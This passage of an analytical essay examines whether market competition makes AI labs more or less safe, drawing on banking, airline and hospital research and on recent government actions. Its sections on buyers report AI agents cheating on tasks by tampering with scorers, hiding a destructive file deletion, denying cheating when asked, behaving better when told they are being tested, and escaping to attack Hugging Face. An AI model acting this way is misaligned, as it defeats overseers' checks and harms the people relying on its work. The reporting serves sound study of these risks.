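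Fixed prices don't guarantee this result. Gaynor and colleagues cite a study of Medicare patients around Los Angeles that found more deaths in more competitive markets, and another that found competition had no effect on deaths from all causes.

The hospital results transfer poorly to AI, even for harm to buyers, because AI labs set their own prices and the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. A lab under price pressure has less to spend on quality of any kind, and it will spend first on what customers notice. English patients had a family doctor to advise them and a booking system that showed waiting times, yet only 45 per cent recalled being offered a choice. AI buyers can try out a model's abilities in minutes but have much more trouble judging its safety.

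### Future profits at stake

Banking research suggests that competition can reduce safety in a different way, even if customers don't want leniency. A firm that expects large profits for years has a lot to lose by failing. Economists call these expected profits a bank's charter value, because the bank needs its charter, or licence, to earn them. If new competitors reduce those profits, a gamble becomes more attractive.

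Suppose safe loans earn a bank 5. Risky loans earn 20 half the time, and otherwise the bank fails and an insurer repays its depositors. If V is the value of the bank's future profits, safe lending is worth 5 + V and risky lending is worth half of (20 + V), so the bank will lend safely if V is above 10. If V is 30, safe lending is worth 35 and risky lending is worth 25. If competition cuts V to 4, safe lending is worth 9 and risky lending is worth 12.

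Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this argument to explain why American deposit insurance worked well for about fifty years before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. Every bank paid the same rate regardless of risk, so the insurance had always rewarded risk-taking. Keeley argued that banks limited their risks while their charters were valuable, until competition eroded that value. He tested this on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Those with more market power held more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and paid less to borrow from uninsured depositors, who evidently considered them safer.

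Concentration can also make banks riskier. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, point out that a bank with few rivals can charge its borrowers more. The borrowers then carry heavier debts and default more often, which makes the bank riskier too. Boyd and de Nicoló describe the evidence as "mixed", which Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, attribute partly to studies that measured either risk or competition well, but not both. In a later version, Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò found no evidence that competition made banks less stable.

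Among Spanish banks, the link between competition and risk depends on the measure of competition. *How does competition impact bank risk-taking?* (2010) found that market concentration had no effect on banks' risk, but that banks with more market power on the Lerner index took less risk. This index is the gap between price and the cost of supplying one more unit, divided by the price, so a bank that charges 5 for a loan that costs it 4 scores 0.2. The published version, *How does competition affect bank risk-taking?* (Jimenez, Lopez and Saurina, 2013), tested whether some competition reduces risk and a lot of it increases risk. It found some support for this curve using concentration, while the Lerner result held only for lending.

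The Lerner result makes sense if banks limit their risks to protect future profits, because the number of banks in a market doesn't show how profitable they are. Likewise, three AI labs in a price war could have less to lose than ten with comfortable margins.

Profits also matter in an industry where failures kill people. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating margins the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. The statistical uncertainty ranges from a reduction of about 15 per cent to no effect.

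The link between profit and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own past, which counts against the explanation that good managers are simply better at both making money and preventing accidents. The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that the largest may have had easier access to money or closer attention from the safety regulator.

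The pattern was less simple in a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, described in BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. Neither airline study measures competition, so they support only the second half of the argument, that money affects safety.

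Frontier labs appear to have enormous future profits to lose. An accident that led a government to shut Anthropic down could wipe out most of its $1.5 trillion valuation. By Keeley's argument, the risk of that loss should make the company careful.

But a bank keeps its charter as long as it survives, whereas a lab may also have to stay ahead of its rivals to keep its future profits. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that destroys the company, and that waiting carries a 3 per cent chance that a rival permanently takes half of the lab's future profits. On average, releasing costs the lab 1 per cent of those profits and waiting costs 1.5 per cent, so the lab releases the model. Doubling the profits doubles both losses and doesn't change the decision. Future profits encourage caution only if an accident threatens them more than a delay does, which is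 more likely when a lab has a secure lead or its rivals have to wait too.

The airline results are more worrying for labs that run short of money. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors, so a bust could tempt them to spend less on tests. But they are also among the most closely watched companies in their industry, and similar scrutiny may have protected safety at the largest airlines.

### Catastrophes without an accident record

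All these studies depend on failures that happen often enough to count. Rose had 726 annual records from individual airlines, containing about 980 accidents, about 120 of them fatal. Even that sample was barely large enough to detect an effect of 7 per cent.

AI catastrophes would provide far less evidence. If each of five labs had a 1 per cent chance of causing one in any year, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would be about 60 per cent. If competition doubled each lab's annual risk to 2 per cent, the chance would still be about 36 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would thus be weak evidence about whether competition had doubled the risk, and after a catastrophe it might be too late to act on the evidence.

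Researchers can study near misses instead, as Rose did. Airlines reported 87 hazardous incidents per million departures in the early 1980s, compared with three accidents. Among smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer incidents. Among the largest airlines, the more profitable ones reported more. Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents. AI incident reports have the same problem. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escapes in 2026 after its staff or monitors noticed them, and a lab that watched its agents less closely would have had less to disclose.

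Near misses are also useful only if they have the same causes as disasters. Rose treats fatal and non-fatal accidents as results of the same process, which is reasonable when luck decides whether a faulty aircraft lands safely. Some AI failures may work like this. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and does little harm could have done much more with better access. But a system capable enough to hide its aims might cause very few small failures before a large one.

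The older studies also measure averages. A careless hospital harms only its own patients, so a lower average death rate is an improvement even if one hospital gets worse. Better average safety among AI labs would be little comfort if the least safe lab could still cause a catastrophe for everyone.

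## Whether customers can make AI companies safer

Customers can push AI companies towards safety only if they suffer from a product's faults, can see those faults before buying, and can buy from another company. The same three conditions probably explain why English hospitals with more rivals improved. Patients suffered from bad care, could learn a little about a hospital beforehand, and could go to another one.

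Customer pressure weakens quickly when a condition only partly holds. In the first section's example, a month of testing cost $10 million and spared buyers $4 million of harm. If half of that harm falls on buyers who can tell which model is riskier, and half of those buyers can switch, the lab risks losing customers over only $1 million of it.

### Consumers with subscriptions

Consumers can change provider fairly easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 people who use AI chat assistants, found that 82.4 per cent used at least two and 52.9 per cent at least three. About 31 per cent of Claude's users had switched to it from another assistant, against 9 per cent of ChatGPT's, probably because many people start with ChatGPT. The respondents knew more about technology than most people, so the general public may switch less. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek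 R1* (2026) notes that people can't easily take their chat history, and the personalisation built on it, to a new provider.

Consumers have less reason to leave an AI company over safety. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper from the think tank CNAS (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), predicts that people will worry about a breach that exposes their own data but much less about a model that makes cyberattacks easier in general. Experience with earlier online products also suggests that few people will study the terms of service.

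The way developers make money from consumers adds to the problem, because advertising, small subscriptions and shopping links all reward a company for attracting many users and keeping them engaged. An assistant that flatters people may hold their attention longer than one that disagrees with them, and users may not see the flattery as a fault. Some of the harm is severe, and new subscribers have little way of judging the danger. Courts are hearing cases in which people killed themselves or others after intensive conversations with chatbots.

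### Businesses that buy model access

Businesses have more to lose than individual users and more staff to look for faults. Gertz and Kilcrease expect established companies to be cautious, especially in regulated industries, where an AI failure could damage their reputation or make them legally liable. They think this caution could lead AI companies to compete to be more reliable. Business customers' caution should affect Anthropic more than OpenAI, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI expected them to supply only about 40 per cent of its revenue by 2030.

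Users' accounts suggest that misbehaving AI agents hurt customers, though usually not badly. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts. About 41 per cent did no real damage, 38 per cent caused a loss the user could recover, 17 per cent were costly to fix, and 3 per cent did irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified these reports, and an AI model classified them. People may also be more likely to post about dramatic failures than minor ones.

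Such faults are harder for customers to see before they buy. Labs publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, but the cards have no common format and are written mainly for technical developers. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a business may therefore buy a riskier model than it wants, or buy nothing.

Asking a model about its behavior is no substitute for testing it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. AISI used another AI model to search for these cases and treats its figures as minimums because the search may have missed some.

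### The Gray Swan tracker

On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests of AI models. Most public data on model safety come from the developers themselves, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the new record should help businesses judge the risk of using a particular model.

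One of the tests in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. The test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

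The table shows, for five of the 20 models, the share of runs in which each model cheated. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each cheated run costs the buyer $5.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $0.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $0.21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $0.40 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $2.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $3.14 |

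A buyer choosing between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon can weigh the 36-cent difference in expected loss against the difference in price. If Neon is more than 36 cents cheaper per run, the buyer saves money by accepting more cheating. The choice also depends on the task, because the difference in expected loss falls to less than 4 cents if a cheated run costs only 50 cents to fix.

A developer's name does not predict these rates well. Google made both Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1 per cent. Small differences between models may mean little, because the estimates are uncertain. Faisal gives an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, or 6 to 39 cents a run in the example.

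Models also rank differently depending on the risk. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. A company whose agents read emails from strangers might therefore prefer one of these models even if it cheats more often than others. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

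A model may behave differently in tests than at work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on one task, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made almost no difference to the earlier Fable 5.1. Peralice describes these results as very tentative. If Gray Swan's result for Fable 5.2 understated its cheating at work by the same ratio, the true rate would be about 20 per cent, and the buyer's expected loss would be $1 a run instead of 21 cents.

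Even experts can miss the cheating. At first, peralice thought the grader had wrongly flagged some of Fable 5.2's answers, but then found that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code. In those tests, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's tests. Buyers can use such scores to rule out the worst models but can't yet rely on them to choose among the best.

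### Switching costs

Switching to a safer model may be expensive for a buyer. Many companies commit to spending a set amount with one cloud provider over several years. If that provider doesn't offer the safer model, the company has to pay a second supplier while still owing money to the first. Bundling also discourages switching. When an assistant comes with office software that a company already pays for, the company has to decide whether a competing assistant is worth its full price.

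Tools built around one model also discourage switching. Staff write instructions, set permissions and check results with a particular model in mind, and they have to repeat much of this work for another. If switching costs $100,000 and saves 36 cents a run, the buyer needs about 280,000 runs to recover the money. At 50,000 runs a month that takes almost six months, by which time both developers will probably have released new models.

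*Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that applications on the OpenRouter marketplace commonly use several models at once, but this may not hold for businesses in general. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter attracts developers who want the option to switch, and that its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. Companies that have already tested and approved a model as part of their systems probably switch more slowly.

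Microsoft's cloud records cover more conventional companies, about half of which used more than one model by mid-2025. But nearly all the widely used models in those records came from OpenAI, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, so a company could use two models and still depend on one developer.

### Firms that build products on a model

Firms that build their own products on a model come closest to meeting all three conditions. They lose customers when the model fails, as in Tsoy's example of the travel agencies. They can also test several models on their own tasks, and many can change models without rebuilding their product. On OpenRouter, use of old model versions declines mainly because individual applications replace them, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. The data don't fit the explanation that applications using old models disappear.

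Several companies may host the same open-weight model, so these firms need to test the version their supplier runs. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of six such models and found that the quality of the same model could vary sharply between hosts. Higher prices reliably bought speed but not quality. One host's version performed almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. The comparison didn't measure cheating, but a model's published cheating rate might be just as misleading about the version a firm rents.

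Application firms also have a financial reason to avoid some safeguards. Gertz and Kilcrease cite estimates that safety measures take up 5 to 16 per cent of the computing needed to run leading models. If a developer passed on the full cost, $50,000 to $160,000 of a firm's $1 million bill would go to these measures. The firm would pay for safeguards that kept its own customers happy, but it could save money by choosing an open-weight model and leaving out the rest.

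### Insurers

Liability insurers have a financial interest in reducing harm to outsiders, because they pay the people their customers injure. If insurers charged more to cover companies that use riskier models, those companies would have a reason to choose safer ones. If a company's agents completed 100,000 runs a year and each cheated run led to a $5 claim, expected claims would be $4,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $40,000 with Gemini 4 Neon. An insurer that trusted the cheating rates behind these estimates could offer a large discount for using Astra.

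Insurers have trouble with the second condition, seeing the fault in advance. Some major insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't identify or measure the risks well enough, according to Gertz and Kilcrease. A few companies sell policies specifically for AI, but that market is still small.

A company whose insurance excludes AI accidents has to pay for them itself, which gives it more reason to choose a careful developer or to do without AI. But if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, victims can't recover the rest from its insurer. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend that governments clarify who is liable for AI accidents and help an insurance market to develop. Better records of ordinary accidents would help insurers set prices, though they would be of little use for estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

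### Has safety changed what people buy?

There is little direct evidence that safety affects what customers buy, and some of the evidence is discouraging. Two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI was turning away new subscribers to its $200 plan. OpenAI may have lost some customers over the attack, but Astra's abilities evidently attracted many others.

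OpenRouter's customers, who can switch models most easily, have moved towards cheaper ones. Closed models had about three-quarters of usage there in December 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that by July 2026 closed models from the four leading US labs had only 23 per cent, although their total usage was still growing. Part of the drop may be because the July figure leaves out other companies' closed models. In Gray Swan's tests in December 2025, the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs, far more often than the best closed models.

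These buyers may have chosen sensibly. *State of AI* finds that customers tend to use closed models for valuable work and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work. If it costs only 5 cents to fix a run in which the model cheated, switching from a model that cheats 0.8 per cent of the time to one that cheats 30 per cent of the time adds an average of about 1.5 cents a run, which a modest price cut easily outweighs.

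Larger businesses that worry about safety may respond mainly by not buying AI. Gertz and Kilcrease cite US Census Bureau surveys in which only 18 per cent of American businesses used AI for any business function. They suggest that legal and cybersecurity teams may forbid AI or limit it to low-risk tasks. This caution reduces every developer's sales, but it rewards safer developers only if buyers can identify them. Published test results could therefore matter more than any increase in buyers' concern.

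### Harm that customers don't feel

Customers may care less about the protections that matter most to other people. Gray Swan also tests how well models resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Single attempts succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. A bank choosing a coding assistant has almost no commercial reason to care about that difference.

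The bank does notice when a safeguard refuses a harmless request. Suppose the bank makes 10 million requests a year, a filter wrongly blocks one in 200, and each refusal wastes $2 of an employee's time. The filter then costs the bank $100,000 a year, so the bank would prefer a model without it, however much harm the filter prevents elsewhere. Some buyers explicitly ask for looser safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

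Customers also have no influence over models they never use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so no customer had compared them with a rival's or could have cancelled a contract for them. Gertz and Kilcrease expect companies to invest less in safeguards for models they plan to keep to themselves. A lab may also use its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

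Even a safeguard that helps both buyers and outsiders is worth less to the buyer than to society. If each cheated run cost the buyer $5 and outsiders $20, cutting the cheating rate from 8 to 0.8 per cent would prevent an average of $1.80 of harm per run, but the buyer would pay at most 36 cents extra per run for it.

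## How market structure changes the power of governments

Governments can act on harm that a lab's customers ignore, and they don't always need a new law. A government can stop a chipmaker from selling abroad, refuse to buy from a lab, or call company heads to a meeting. These steps are easier when there are few companies. But a government may use its power for something other than safety, and it may hesitate to use that power against a company whose products it needs.

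### Chips and the machines that make them

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. It works only if the buyer can't get them elsewhere. If only one company makes an advanced chip, one government can stop a foreign lab from getting it, but if ten companies in ten countries make it, all ten governments have to refuse. Lithography is close to the single-supplier case. The Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China, and no other company sells them, so China has to develop its own.

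The United States also claims authority, under its foreign direct product rule, over some foreign goods made with American technology or software. TSMC depends on both, so the rule covers advanced chips that it makes in Taiwan. In 2023, American pressure helped persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of less advanced chipmaking equipment. A country that neither hosts such suppliers nor has leverage over them can't do this. Brazil could forbid its companies to sell accelerators to a lab, but the lab would keep buying from Nvidia.

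Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could still rent them remotely in data centres outside China. The newest American rule, issued in November by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), is meant to close this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, or to companies from other countries under an American arms embargo.

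"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that American export rules use for chips. An H100 has a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

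On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia said it would stop selling its H200 chip in China. Until then, Nvidia had sent the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff on them (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Few reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government was refusing most deliveries, probably to create demand for Chinese chips.

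A choke point gives a government power only while that government wants to use it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The tariff also gave the government a financial reason to let the chips through. By November the policy had reversed, and BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the new rule.

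The controls have also leaked. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from exporting to China, and that the training may have happened in data centres abroad. Controls also weaken over time, because each refusal gives Chinese buyers another reason to support domestic chipmakers. ASML's position should last longer, since an EUV machine is much harder to copy than a chip.

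It isn't clear that any of this makes AI safer. The controls exist for national security, and they limit careful and careless Chinese labs alike. They may widen the lead of American labs over Chinese ones, which would help if the American labs used that lead to be more careful. But they don't change the gap between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are one another's closest rivals.

### What the price of computing does to safety

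A government with influence over a few chip and cloud companies could also change what labs pay for computing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model what this would do to safety. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. The results are

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

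A and B measure how productive a developer's research is, while α and β determine how quickly extra computing improves results. The important term, θ, measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all the developers' performance. A developer with safety level s avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s).

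Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical developers, more expensive computing raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and θ is 2. If cheaper chips let two developers use four times as much computing for both safety and performance, performance doubles. The extra safety computing doubles safety, but the better performance divides it by four, so safety halves. If both developers started at s = 4, each one's chance of avoiding disaster falls from 80 to 67 per cent, and the chance that both avoid it falls from 64 to 44 per cent.

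If θ = 0.5, the same cheap chips raise the chance that both developers avoid disaster from 64 to 72 per cent. Developers in the full model can also change how they divide their computing, which would probably weaken both effects. A tax on chips could therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on θ, which nobody has measured for frontier models.

Subsidizing only one developer's computing can also lower safety. A small discount mainly lets the developer race harder, unless θ is low. A very large discount leaves its rivals unable to compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. This is the argument for a safe lead again, except that a subsidy creates the lead. It assumes that the developer cares about performance only because it wants to win. A lab that earned more from a better model would still spend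 some of the subsidy on capability.

Giving the discount to the more careful developer reliably improves safety only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do, and no system except the winner's can cause a disaster. If the developer is only somewhat more careful, the discount often lowers safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up.

Helping the developer that fears a disaster less can even be better, because the more fearful developer won't cut safety as much when it falls behind, and the bolder one has less need to cut safety once it is ahead. Subsidising the more productive developer works best when θ is moderately high. In one example with a half-price discount and a very high θ, giving no subsidy was safest.

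Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, so they are patterns that have not been proved. The model also keeps the number of developers fixed. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of giving a favoured lab a moderate amount of cheap computing in the name of safety. Cloud companies already do something similar for commercial reasons when they offer their partners better terms.

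### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments are also large customers. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but the two later fell out over its terms. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused both restrictions and wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

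The talks collapsed in late February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for classified work. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's main demand, that the department could use the models for all lawful purposes.

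The label restricts the military's use of Claude and stops defence contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. The restriction on contractors probably worries Anthropic more than the lost contract, which was small for a company that raised $81 billion in November.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the court considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had enough grounds to see Claude's continued use in its systems as a security risk. Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft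 Henderson dissented.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

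Competition between suppliers helped the Pentagon here. Suppose Claude is worth 100 to the Pentagon without restrictions and 80 with them, and a rival's unrestricted model is worth 90. If there were no rival, the Pentagon could bargain hard, but if Anthropic held firm, the Pentagon would do better to accept Claude with restrictions than to go without. Because the rival exists, the Pentagon can drop Anthropic and get a model worth 90 instead.

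If the rival insisted on the same restrictions and its model fell to 72, the Pentagon would do better to accept Anthropic's terms. The willingness of at least one rival to accept the Pentagon's terms weakened Anthropic's position more than the number of rivals did. This is a race to the bottom in which the customer asks for the lower standard, much as New York's drivers wanted lenient tests.

Some people will side with the Pentagon because an elected government answers to voters and courts, unlike a company that decides how an army may use its tools. Konwinski made a similar objection when Anthropic restricted help for rival developers. The counterargument is that a use may be lawful only because the law hasn't caught up with the technology. For example, AI could let agencies analyse information about millions of people that they previously lacked the staff to read. Whichever side is right,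 a large buyer used competition to remove a safeguard, so we can't assume that powerful customers will push labs towards caution.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer may need that ability to correct a dangerous fault after delivery. If military buyers treat this ability as a threat, labs that want defence work have a reason to give it up.

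A government could use the same buying power to demand outside tests or better security. Labs would have a strong reason to agree, because a lab that refused would lose the contract to a rival.

### The White House accord

Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in signing a voluntary safety accord at the White House. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord covers subjects including internal controls, audits and board oversight. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

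The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

After a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

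An agreement like this is far easier to reach with six companies than with fifty. If each company independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, there would be a 53 per cent chance that all six did. With the 47 developers of language models that the OECD counted in April, that chance would be less than 1 per cent. A government can also notice more quickly when one of six companies hasn't hired an auditor.

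It is harder to say how voluntary the accord was. Each company had something to lose by staying away. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's label in court, Nvidia needed export licences, and several of the others sell to the government. The administration was also considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But the labs had their own reasons to want rivals to accept the same audits, and two weeks later Anthropic was already letting outside evaluators into the company.

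If companies follow the accord mainly because they fear displeasing the government, it will last only as long as the government cares about it. A company that misses the December deadline will break no law, and an administration that has lost interest can ignore the lapse without telling anyone. The bills before Congress would take longer to put in place, but an administration would find them harder to ignore once they became law.

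### The NSA's request

The most direct attempt to slow the labs down concerned cryptography research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. The agency reportedly also asked them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. Faisal (2026) says in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the request was several weeks old by then.

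The labs themselves prompted the NSA's effort to slow down AI. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether every lab paused.

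Anthropic and OpenAI replied on 5 December with a joint statement that announced no pause (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had restricted access to the findings. They said they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. But they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, and pointed out that other countries also have research labs.

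OpenAI had nevertheless restricted some of this work. According to a report that Faisal cites, Mark Chen, who leads its research, ordered staff in mid-November not to use the company's models on mathematics that might undermine encryption. The report doesn't establish whether the NSA's request was the reason.

VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which in some ways resembles "a secret regulatory regime". The agency has disputed reports that it asked companies to pause research, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

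If the reports are right, concentration made this kind of oversight possible. The government had to speak to only two or three companies, and their discussions stayed secret for months. If there had been fifty labs near the frontier, officials would not have known which ones to contact, and any one lab could have made the others' restraint pointless by publishing its results. In their reply, the labs make the same point about other countries, whose researchers the NSA cannot ask to stop.

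Secrecy was useful while the weaknesses were dangerous to reveal, but it also makes the arrangement hard to judge. The NSA could gain from methods that break other countries' codes, so it has reasons beyond public safety to want to monitor the research. Outsiders can't see which models the government held back, or why, and a lab that loses a private dispute with the government has no public ruling to appeal.

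### When a government needs its suppliers

A government that relies on a company will find it hard to punish that company. In the Pentagon example, the Pentagon loses 100 by dropping Claude if there is no other supplier, but only 10 if a rival's model is worth 90. Without a rival, its threat to drop Claude isn't very believable. A second supplier therefore strengthens the government's hand, which can help it enforce safeguards at a careless lab but also press a careful lab to remove them.

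The Pentagon couldn't replace Claude at once, even with OpenAI ready to step in, and President Trump gave it six months to stop using the model. The administration had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but within ten weeks of winning in the appeals court, it had signed the accord with the company and consulted it closely about encryption. The government still needed the expertise of Anthropic's researchers, even though it could exclude the company from military systems.

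Governments may depend on the labs more for information than for products. The government learned about the cryptographic weaknesses because the labs chose to report them. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the leading models thoroughly, and Faisal notes that the agency has been running its own AI-driven tests of cryptographic standards. Without independent tests of the models, a regulator has to rely on a lab's own account of how dangerous its newest model is, and a lab that expects to be punished for bad news may report less of it.

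Nvidia is even harder to replace, and punishing it would hurt the American labs that need its chips. The November rule shows that the government can still impose a large cost on the company. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to Technopolis News. But Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the backlog of orders for newer chips would protect its overall revenue. The government was able to be strict partly because other customers were waiting for everything Nvidia could make.

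### Countries with and without suppliers

These sources of power are very unevenly spread.

| Government | What it can control | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The leading labs, Nvidia and the three largest clouds, as well as many foreign chips made with American technology | It needs the labs' products and knowledge, and most of its best chips come from Taiwan |
| China | Its own labs, access to a very large market, and most of the world's refining of rare earths | It can't buy EUV machines, and its chips are weaker for training |
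| European Union | Access to a large market and, through the Dutch government, ASML | None of the three leading labs is European |
| Taiwan and South Korea | TSMC in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea | Both rely on American military support |
| Countries without a key supplier | What companies sell within their borders | Labs can leave, and advanced chips may need an American licence |

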